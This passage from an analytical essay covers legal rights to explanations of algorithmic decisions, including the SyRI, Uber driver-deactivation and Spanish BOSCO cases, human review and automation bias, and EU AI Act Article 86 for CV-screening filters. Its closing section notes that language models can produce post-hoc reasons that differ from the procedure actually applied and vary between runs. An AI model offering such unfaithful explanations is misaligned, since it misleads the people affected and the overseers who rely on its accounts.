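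The court could not tell whether the government's description of SyRI was true. It held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because nobody could verify how the model worked or whether it discriminated. This mattered more because the authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. The court also objected to the amount of data involved, and to the fact that nobody independent checked before each project whether the authorities needed it all. But it accepted that fraud justified some intrusion, and it left open whether other safeguards could make up for a secret model. It did not order the government to disclose the model.

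### Who bears the cost of not knowing

The importance of the score explains part of the difference between Houston and Wisconsin. In Houston a low score could end a career, whereas the Wisconsin court thought Loomis's judge had given COMPAS little or no weight. The score's importance does not explain the Dutch result, because a SyRI report could not be the sole basis for a penalty.

A better explanation is that the courts put the burden of uncertainty on different parties. Loomis had to show that using the score had made his sentencing unfair, so his ignorance of the formula weakened his case. The Dutch government had to justify an intrusion into private life, so its refusal to disclose the model weakened its case. The Houston district asked the court to rule without a trial, so the court had to read the evidence in the teachers' favour, and the district had already conceded that the teachers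 could not reproduce their scores. The Dutch approach seems the fairest, since the authority that chooses a secret system is the one that can arrange for somebody to check it.

American courts often still leave the burden with the individual. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one exception, *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. The defence also pointed to FST, a similar program. An audit of FST's code had uncovered an undocumented design choice that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

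### Running the calculation again

Suppose Houston had mistakenly linked twelve of a colleague's students to a teacher, then written to her that her students' mathematics scores had risen less than the state average. The letter would have been clear and would have described the calculation accurately, but she could not have learned of the error from it. An expert who reran the calculation with the correct list of students would have found the mistake. Nobody has to put a model's workings into words to rerun it, so this check can also work for a model that is too complex to explain. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a mathematical formula was not an adequate explanation for a customer whom a phone company had refused, but the Houston teachers' expert needed a formula to check the ratings.

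Replication is expensive, though, and a union can afford an expert more easily than a single teacher can. In Houston it would also have required other people's test results, so an independent examiner might have had to do it in confidence. Replication also requires the authority to keep the version of the model it used. Cen and colleagues point out that a company may update or withdraw a model before anyone can examine it, leaving the affected person in the same position as the air traffic controllers without their samples. Even a successful replication shows only that the authority followed its method, which may itself be bad.

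When a law defines the right answer, outsiders can avoid some of these difficulties by programming the legal rules themselves. Civio (2025), a Spanish transparency foundation, did this with BOSCO, the government program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. Civio had built its own application to help people claim the discount, and its results differed from BOSCO's, according to an account published by the Italian university LUMSA. In 2018 Civio asked the government for BOSCO's source code, a description of its functions and its test cases. After appealing to Spain's transparency council, it obtained everything except the code. *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) recounts how Civio used this material to prove that BOSCO was excluding people entitled to the discount. Houston's teachers had no comparable standard, because no law specified what a teacher's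 score should be.

On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court also ordered the government to release the code, in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Quintana Carretero, 2025). According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the judges treated explainability as a guarantee against arbitrary or biased decisions and held that neither national security nor intellectual property automatically justifies secrecy. The ruling goes further than the SyRI judgment, which struck down a system but left its model secret. Still, an applicant whose income the government recorded incorrectly would need her own file as well as the code.

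McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), an American ruling of 7 May, dealt with the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting project, had used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. The judge ruled against the government on free speech, equal protection and lack of authority, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. On those grounds, cancelling a grant because of its subject was unlawful even if ChatGPT had classified it correctly, so the ruling neither extends nor limits the due process argument from Houston. If the criterion had been lawful, a scholar whose grant ChatGPT had misclassified would have needed a way to check the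 result, and asking ChatGPT the same question again might have produced a different answer.

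## Uber's automated driver suspensions and the role of human review

Some Uber drivers who lost their accounts knew less about why than the Houston teachers, who knew which number had counted against them. The drivers knew only that Uber had accused them of fraud. When four of them sued, Uber said its employees had reviewed the software's findings before ending anyone's contract. If the employees had really made the decisions, the decisions were not solely automated, and Uber could owe the drivers much less of an explanation under the GDPR.

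### How drivers lost their accounts

Between 2018 and 2022, drivers could lose access to Uber's app for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber's systems looked for suspicious patterns in trips. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, mentions drivers who appeared to take needless detours to raise the fare or to accept trips they did not intend to complete. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, adds drivers who repeatedly cancel rides within a short time.

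These patterns can have innocent causes. Suppose the police close a bridge, and a driver's detour turns an estimated nine-kilometre trip into 14 kilometres. The software has measured the distance correctly, but the driver has not cheated anyone. He could easily explain the detour if someone told him which trip had been flagged.

The four drivers in the Dutch case received messages saying that Uber had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, only one message described what the driver had supposedly done, so the other three drivers had no specific allegation to answer. Uber also told at least one of the four that it might notify the police in some circumstances.

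### Two employees in Kraków

Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated. Their instructions required them to consider facts besides the software's alert, and WageIndicator's *March 2021* notes that both had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. The Amsterdam District Court accepted in 2021 that people had made these decisions.

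On the same day, the Dutch court ruled against Ola, a competing ride-hailing company, and ordered it to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023. One concerned the four deactivated drivers, and the other two concerned data requests from six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, and the App Drivers & Couriers Union supported all three cases.

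The appeal court reversed the lower court's finding on human review for three of the four deactivated drivers. Uber had said in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions when deactivating users it identified as fraudulent. The company had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) reports that the court also did not know what qualifications the employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers the risk team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

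This finding concerns what Uber managed to prove. The employees in Kraków may have studied every trip carefully, but Uber had the records that could have shown this and did not produce them. As with SyRI, the Dutch benefit fraud system, the uncertainty counted against the organisation that could have resolved it.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said someone had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute this. The court found it plausible enough that a person had been involved.

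### What Uber and Ola had to explain

Besides deactivation, Biber lists assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores" among the decisions the court treated as automated. To decide whether pricing affected drivers significantly, as Article 22 requires, the court looked at Uber's pricing system as a whole. The system applies to every passenger a driver carries, so the separate decisions together determine the driver's income, even if a single fare may seem too small to matter.

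The companies had to disclose the factors in these decisions and the weight of each "at an aggregate level". In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) points out that the information also had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. He reads this as requiring a real explanation of the individual decision. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed this requirement two years later in the Austrian phone contract case.

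Aggregate weights would do little to help the driver who detoured around the closed bridge. He might learn that detours count for 30 per cent of a fraud assessment and cancellations for 25 per cent, and still not know which trip to defend. He needs the date, the route and the rule that his trip triggered. A rule-based system should be able to supply all three, so secrecy was a much greater obstacle to explanation in these cases than complexity.

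Uber and Ola both argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The concern about fraud has some merit, because if a company announces that it flags drivers after ten cancellations in an hour, some will stop at nine. But the company can tell a driver which of their cancellations looked suspicious without publishing the threshold. The court similarly found that refusing to disclose anything was disproportionate because the companies could give partial information.

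In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied with the order for two of the drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber had sent the two drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day. The judge thought that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model.

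### The fine of €824,990,000

The drivers in Amsterdam had challenged permanent deactivations for fraud. A separate complaint from France led to a ruling on temporary suspensions and low ratings. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took the cases of 171 French drivers to the French data protection authority, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring data outside the EU.

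The Dutch authority adopted its third decision on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. According to the summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber broke the ban in Article 22 by deactivating drivers automatically and breached Article 13 by telling them too little about this. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions concerned.

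Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. These replies meet some of the findings better than others:

| Decision | Uber's account | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | Usually brief | Automated, according to the regulator |
| Permanent deactivation for low ratings | Never automated | Sometimes automated, according to the regulator |
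| Permanent deactivation for fraud, three drivers | Two employees reviewed each case | Automated, according to the appeal court |
| Permanent deactivation for fraud, fourth driver | Interview beforehand | Human involvement, according to the appeal court |

The dispute about low ratings is the only one in which the parties directly contradict each other on the facts. Uber's defence on temporary suspensions concerns how much harm they did. A driver blocked for a few hours may lose one shift, but a two-week block may leave him unable to pay the rent, so the length of the suspensions matters a good deal to the size of the fine. The regulator has not published the number of drivers affected.

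Uber gave one figure, saying that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of a five-year period and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126 therefore overstates the amount per driver, at about €6.5 million.

European regulators also consider a company's size when they set fines. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the penalty is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4 per cent.

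The regulator says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had issued a final decision. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### A reviewer who sees only the alert

Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. Human review helps drivers only if the reviewer can find mistakes, and it may also remove their right to an explanation.

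Suppose Uber has an employee approve every suspension. The employee's screen shows "high fraud risk: detours", and she clicks "confirm". If a court accepts this as real human involvement, the decision is not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read Article 15 as requiring an account of the logic only for solely automated decisions, so the driver could not demand one. The employee could not provide one either, because she knows only what the screen shows. The driver would have a weaker claim than the drivers whose accounts Uber blocked unlawfully.

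The fourth driver's case was a milder version of this. This driver had heard the accusation and had a chance to answer it, which is probably more useful than a list of aggregate weights. But the court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused the driver's request for information about the software. If the software had flagged the driver because of a faulty GPS signal, that might never have come up in the interview.

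Metikoš criticises the court's narrow reading of Article 15, which requires information about automated decision-making and, "at least in those cases", about its logic. The appeal court conceded that the Dutch text could cover partly automated decisions, but relied on the English and French versions to exclude them. Metikoš argues that those versions are just as ambiguous, and that the Austrian data protection authority had ordered an explanation in 2020 without finding that the decision was fully automated.

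The SCHUFA judgment, issued eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, gives drivers another argument. If a credit score counts as a decision when a bank draws strongly on it, a fraud alert might count as one when an employee nearly always confirms it. However, SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, and a driver would still have to find out how often employees disagree with the alerts.

### How often reviewers disagree

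Even the rate at which reviewers overrule the software can mislead. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, 50 of them wrongly. A careful reviewer clears 45 of those 50 and mistakenly clears five fraudsters. A careless reviewer clears 50 drivers at random. Both overrule the software in 5 per cent of cases, but the careless reviewer clears only two or three innocent drivers on average. A useful test therefore has to measure what reviewers do when the software is wrong.

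In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 80 to 20 per cent. The radiologists could see the whole image, so they had more information than a reviewer with a one-line fraud alert.

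Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again, and officers can raise its rating. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that officers kept the automatic rating in 95 per cent of cases. Biber cites a report that of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had a rating of low or non-specific risk. These deaths show that an officer's power to raise a rating is of little use if the officer has no reason to doubt it. They do not give an error rate, because they leave out the women with low ratings who were not attacked.

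Human reviewers sometimes catch a system's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. The workers followed the software's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had information from the call reporting a concern and from the family's records.

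It is also unclear whether people trust software more than they trust other people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, 1,345 of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. So replacing the software's alert with a colleague's summary might not make a reviewer more sceptical.

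In a 2022 article, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. He worries that oversight makes faulty systems seem more legitimate than they are. The Allegheny study suggests that his conclusion is too pessimistic when reviewers have independent information and the authority to use it. According to the appeal court, Uber had shown neither that its employees spoke to the three drivers nor that they were qualified to judge the cases. Uber could have produced better evidence by inserting known false alerts into the employees' work and counting how many they rejected.

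### Written reasons in the EU, safeguards in the UK

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive removes much of the advantage a company gains from adding a human reviewer, because it covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. It also protects both self-employed people and employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a state is late, drivers there will find it hard to enforce the directive against a private company, because directives generally bind states and not businesses.

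Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. If an automated system supported that decision, the platform must also give the worker a written statement of reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must answer that request within two weeks. The staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them and protection from dismissal for doing so.

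The UK, by contrast, has replaced its general ban on solely automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have permitted them subject to safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data. Otherwise, a company that makes a significant decision by software alone must give the person information about it and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

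A decision counts as solely automated in the UK if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, which should make it harder to count a quick click as a review. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if the driver knows little or nothing about the alert that started the process.

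When an earlier British bill proposed similar changes in 2023, Worker Info Exchange warned that it would remove the protections workers had just won in Amsterdam. The warning was partly right, because a London driver can no longer object to a suspension simply because software made it, unless sensitive data are involved. The driver can still ask for human intervention afterwards and has a right of access to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. British courts may take account of the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on what that information must contain, but they do not have to follow it.

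For the driver who went round the closed bridge, the difference is mostly timing. In Lyon, under a national law that follows the directive, a person has to decide on the suspension before the driver loses any work, and he receives reasons the same day. In London, the software can suspend him first, and he has to ask for a person to review the case. The British approach has an advantage when waiting is dangerous, for instance if a passenger has just reported an assault. In a fare dispute, there is little reason to stop the driver's income before someone has checked the map.

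The directive also has a weakness. It requires reasons for the decision, but a reviewer who has seen only "high fraud risk: detours" could write that the driver made unjustified detours. That would help the driver only if the letter identified the trips. The directive also requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their systems and their relative importance, but like the aggregate weights ordered in Amsterdam, these describe the system rather than the driver's case.

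Drivers are entitled to written reasons only for the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment for completed work. For other automated decisions, including the fare for a trip, they can ask for an explanation, which may be oral. A collective claim against Uber, described in a document published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, alleges that setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically also violates Article 22. If the claim succeeds, Uber cannot comply by hiring more reviewers in Kraków, because no company could have a person review every fare or every ride it assigns. Uber would have to change how it sets pay and assigns rides, or find an exception that permits the automation.

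## A hiring filter under the EU AI Act

The Platform Work Directive protects people who already work through an app. Someone whose application for an ordinary job is screened out by software has to rely on other laws, such as Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which entitles people to an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them. But other companies probably hold much of the information needed for a good explanation, and the EU has postponed the duties to create and share it until December 2027.

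Suppose a logistics company advertises for a warehouse manager and receives 400 applications. It screens them with a filter bought from a software firm. The filter extracts the text of each CV and sends it to another company's language model with instructions to compare it with the advertisement. The model returns a score out of 100 and a short comment. A recruiter reads the 40 applications with the highest scores and rejects the other 360 unread. One applicant scores 58 and ranks 112th, with the comment "limited leadership experience". She has managed a team for five years, but her CV has two columns and the filter joined the lines wrongly, so the model read five years as one year.

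The logistics company is the deployer and the software firm is the provider under the Act's definitions, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer only, so neither the software firm nor the model company owes her one under that article.

### Which decisions count

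Article 86 applies to the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes screening job applicants. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and rating someone's suitability for a job from their work history is profiling. The filter should therefore not be exempt, even if the software firm argues that it merely puts applications in order for a recruiter.

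The employer must also have taken its decision "on the basis of the output" of the system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's consumer protection ministry, describes a dispute about this phrase. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, and Feiler and Forgó would exclude decisions that a system only partly prepares. Hospes and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the output need only have been relevant and more than a minor factor. They point out that a recital cannot override an article, and that Article 86 can apply even if a human makes the final decision.

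The dispute matters to the man in 38th place but not to the applicant in 112th, because nobody read her application. The recruiter reads his CV, sees a mark of 71 beside it and prefers ten other candidates. On the narrow reading, he probably has no right to an explanation. On the broad reading, he has one if the mark had a real influence on the recruiter, but he can't know whether it did until the employer explains how it used the mark.

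The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so the applicant's own view is relevant. Commentators disagree about whether purely financial harm counts, and the final text omits the phrase "socio-economic well-being", which was in the European Parliament's draft. A rejected job applicant can probably avoid that argument, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to work in a freely chosen occupation. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, also lists exclusion from a job selection as an example of a relevant impact.

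A rejected applicant clearly has the right to ask for an explanation. Lawyers disagree about whether a company does, such as a one-person business refused a loan. Hospes and colleagues recommend assuming that it does until a court decides.

### The main elements of the decision

The employer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The role is easier to explain. According to Hospes and colleagues, the employer should explain at what stage it used the system, for what purpose, how far its staff could depart from the result and whether they did so in this case. The logistics company can provide this information without help. It would have to tell the applicant that a filter ranked everyone and that no human read her CV, which may be more useful to her than any list of factors.

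The Act does not define "main elements". In a comment that Hospes and colleagues cite, Hacker takes the narrow view that the employer need not explain which input features had the most influence, unless those features are themselves main elements. That exception leaves the question largely open. On the narrow view, the employer could write that it compared applications with the advertisement and that hers showed limited leadership experience. She might conclude that the company wanted someone with ten years' experience.

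Hospes and colleagues would require much more, including the data behind the decision, how those data contributed to it, the likely effects on the person and a rough account of how the algorithm works. The applicant would then learn that the filter had counted one year of leadership, and she could reply that she has five.

The drafting history gives some support to both views. The Parliament's draft required an explanation of the "main parameters" of the decision and "the related input data". The final text has "main elements" and omits the input data. Hospes and colleagues read "elements" as broader than "parameters", partly because of dictionary definitions, but this is weak evidence, and the omission of input data suggests a narrower reading. Their better argument relies on Recital 171, which states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The applicant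 already has her CV, so to contest the decision she needs to know how the filter evaluated it.

BEUC goes further still and wants the explanation to help people recognise breaches of the Act itself, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator under Article 85. This works for human oversight, because the employer can admit that nobody read the application. It works less well for biased data, because the bias usually shows up only when someone compares many applicants. BEUC asks for official guidelines on Article 86, and for new legislation if they prove insufficient. The Act's list of topics for Commission guidelines includes the duties of deployers in Article 26, but not Article 86.

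The text also leaves open whether the stated reasons must be the real ones. After receiving the applicant's request, a recruiter could read her CV for the first time, notice that she has no forklift licence and give that as the reason, although it played no part in the rejection. BEUC's argument from the Austrian phone contract case helps here, because Article 86 uses the GDPR's word "meaningful" for much the same purpose. If the ruling carries over, the employer must explain the principles it "actually applied", which did not include a rule about forklift licences.

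### When the GDPR comes first

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide it. The recruiter rejected the applicant in 112th place without reading her CV, so the decision was probably solely automated, in which case the GDPR entitles her to an explanation. BEUC takes a broad view of what an explanation must contain, but concludes that Article 86 does not apply in such a case. Hospes and colleagues think both rights can apply together because their contents differ. For example, the GDPR does not expressly require an account of the system's role in the procedure. The drafting history counts against their view, because the Parliament's draft stated that the new right would apply independently of the GDPR, and the final text replaced that statement with the "to the extent that" limit.

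Together, the narrow readings of Article 86 would leave it with very little effect. One limits it to decisions based mainly on a system's output, and the other excludes it completely whenever the GDPR applies. If the SCHUFA ruling on decisive credit scores extends to an employer's own filter, the GDPR would cover nearly every decision based mainly on a mark, leaving almost none under Article 86. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, already describes the Article 86 right as lingering in the shadow of its GDPR equivalent. Courts generally avoid interpretations that deprive a provision of any effect, so at least one of these narrow readings is probably wrong.

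The man in 38th place has the most to gain from a broad reading of Article 86. A recruiter read his CV and made a real choice, so the GDPR's right to an explanation probably does not help him. The applicant in 112th place loses little either way if her request mentions both laws. Article 86 sets no deadline for the employer's reply. Hospes and colleagues suggest borrowing the GDPR's limit of one month, which the employer can extend by two months for complex requests.

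### Who holds the evidence

The employer's screen shows the mark, the rank and the comment, but none of these reveals that the filter misread the CV. To find the mistake and test whether it mattered, the employer needs material that someone else probably holds.

| Material | Likely holder | Duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mark, rank and comment | Employer | Keep logs under its control (Article 26) |
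| Text that the filter extracted from her CV | Software firm | Build in logging and keep logs under its control (Articles 12 and 19) |
| Design of the filter and its test results | Software firm | Write technical documentation (Article 11) and instructions for use (Article 13) |
| Exact version of the language model | Model company | Agree with the software firm on information and access (Article 25) |

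The technical documentation is the fullest account of the filter, but the software firm writes it for regulators and certification bodies. Article 11 doesn't entitle the employer or the applicant to a copy. The employer receives the instructions for use. Under the standard given in RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, deployers must be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explanation techniques to two items that the Act requires in the instructions only "where applicable". A firm whose filter has no explanation function may therefore have little to include under those items. Even good instructions describe the filter in general, so they might warn that it has trouble with two-column CVs but can't show that it misread a particular applicant's CV.

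A log could show what text the filter extracted from a CV. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use. Explaining a decision to the person concerned is not among these purposes. The software firm could therefore log the time, the mark and any crash but not the extracted text, and argue that it had complied. The employer could reply that nobody can monitor a CV filter without seeing what it reads.

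A technical standard could settle such details, but ISO/IEC 24970, the planned international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. When the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, it cited delays in standards generally as a reason.

Who holds the logs depends on who runs the software. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows the same limit for providers. If the filter runs on the software firm's servers, the employer may have no logs to keep. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. If an applicant is rejected in January 2028 and requests one in August, the logs may already have been deleted without breaching the Act.

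Article 25 requires the model company to make a written agreement with the software firm about the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to meet its own obligations. But the employer has the duty to explain the rejection, and Article 25 does not require either company to make a similar agreement with the employer. A careful employer would write one into its purchase contract, including a right to the extracted text and to a rerun of any disputed application. A small company buying standard software may not have the bargaining power to get these terms.

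Human oversight could have caught the error earlier. Article 14 requires the software firm to design the filter so that people can understand its output and override it, and Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to competent staff with the necessary authority. A recruiter who regularly read a random sample of low-ranked CVs would probably have noticed that the filter scrambled those with two columns. But neither article requires anyone to read every rejected application or write down why they accepted a mark.

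If all three companies pooled their records, they could show that the model had read "one year". They could correct the figure, run the model several times and see whether the applicant's mark rose high enough for the recruiter to read her CV. If it did, she would have a strong case for reconsideration, although nobody would have explained how the model arrives at its marks. An applicant who got a low mark even though the filter read her CV correctly would be worse off, because the pooled records might contain neither a mistake nor a reason for the mark.

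Regulators can get more of this material than she can. National bodies that enforce equality law may ask the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems, for documentation that the Act requires, and the authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could use the software firm's test results to look for a pattern of discrimination, but it would still need the logs to find out what happened to one CV.

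### A right that starts before the records

The EU changed the timetable just before most of these rules were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 11 to 14, 19, 25 and 26. For the uses in Annex III, these sections will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

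Article 86 is in Chapter IX, for which the amending regulation kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's Sozialministerium, gave the same date for Article 86 before the amendment. On the face of it, the applicant can already demand an explanation, while the software firm does not yet have to build in logging and the employer does not yet have to keep logs.

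The employer can argue that it owes her nothing yet, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies hiring filters as high-risk is in Article 6, which is among the postponed provisions. She could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so it does not need Article 6 to identify the systems it covers.

Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III applies, the Act covers its "operators" only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. The amendment moved the date to December 2027 for systems like this one. Operators include deployers, and the paragraph's opening words make an exception only for the Act's outright bans. Read literally, it therefore exempts the employer from Article 86 as well. Every filter in use today came onto the market before December 2027, and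 none can yet have changed after it, so the right would not yet bind any employer, even once it had started to apply.

The applicant can reply that the preamble describes this as a grace period for providers, and that its reasons for the delay have little to do with explaining a decision. She can add that legislators could have listed Article 86 with the postponed provisions if they had wanted to postpone it. This is a reasonable argument about their purpose, but the wording of an article supports the employer. Until a court decides, an applicant should treat Article 86 as uncertain support and base her request mainly on the GDPR wherever it applies.

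The exemption could last well beyond 2027. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules as long as the design stays unchanged. A filter that first goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never need the logs that Article 12 requires. Replacing its language model should count as a significant change, since the model produces the marks, but the amendment does not address this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays unchanged, so an applicant to a city council could have better protection than an applicant to a private company using the same filter.

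The delay also affects whether she finds out about the filter. Article 26 will require employers to tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, and a recital adds that employers should mention the right to an explanation. Until then, she may have a right to an explanation without knowing there is a filter to ask about. The Act's disclosure rules for people who interact directly with AI have applied since August 2026. If a chatbot interviews her, the provider must make sure she knows it is a machine, but those rules do not require anyone to tell her that software ranked her CV.

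### How agents fit the categories

The Act has no separate duties for agents, but its definition of an AI system covers software with "varying levels of autonomy" that produces recommendations or decisions, which includes a hiring agent. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* supports this reading by listing AI agents beside chatbots among systems that interact directly with people. The European Union's July regulation also mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes that describe what certification bodies are competent to assess. For Annex III uses, their assessments currently cover only biometric systems. Kowalski (2026) notes that guidance on which systems count as high-risk was still in draft in August 2026.

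The Act's rules on input data are harder to apply to agents. Suppose the logistics company replaces its filter with an agent that also looks applicants up online. The agent finds a newspaper report about a theft by another woman with an applicant's name and recommends rejecting the applicant. The report counts as input data, because the definition includes data that a system has "directly acquired". But Article 26 makes the employer responsible for the relevance of input data only as far as the employer controls that data, and the agent chose this source. The software firm has to test its agent in general but could not have tested this particular search.

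If the employer told the applicant only that the agent had flagged her honesty as a concern, she would not know what to dispute. Hospes and colleagues count preliminary decisions that determine the outcome among the main elements. On that reading, the employer would have to tell her that the agent had matched her to the report, which it could do only if someone had recorded the match.

An employer that uses a general-purpose agent to choose between job applicants may also become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, not just its deployer. Once the postponed rules apply, it would need technical documentation and logging for software it did not build. The original provider must help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be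 enough to exclude that use. The employer would then owe the applicant an explanation and the regulator a technical file, but would have no right under Article 25 to the original provider's help with either.

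## Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

The logistics company's hiring filter returned a comment with each score, and the rejected manager's comment was "limited leadership experience". A language model can write a specific, readable reason for any decision, and will expand on it if asked. An employer or lender could most easily answer a demand for reasons by forwarding that text. To meet the standard the Court of Justice set in the Austrian phone contract case, the text would have to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied".

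A lender's letter explaining a refusal could draw on two kinds of text from a language model. One is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. This text can affect the answer because the model generates each word from everything that precedes it. The other is an explanation requested after the decision, too late to affect it. If an applicant complains six weeks after a refusal, the lender might give the model her file and the decision and ask why she was refused. Unless the lender also supplies the original reasoning, the model has to construct an account from the file and the outcome. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that such explanations can vary between runs even when the input is identical, so a lender could ask several times and send the version it liked best.

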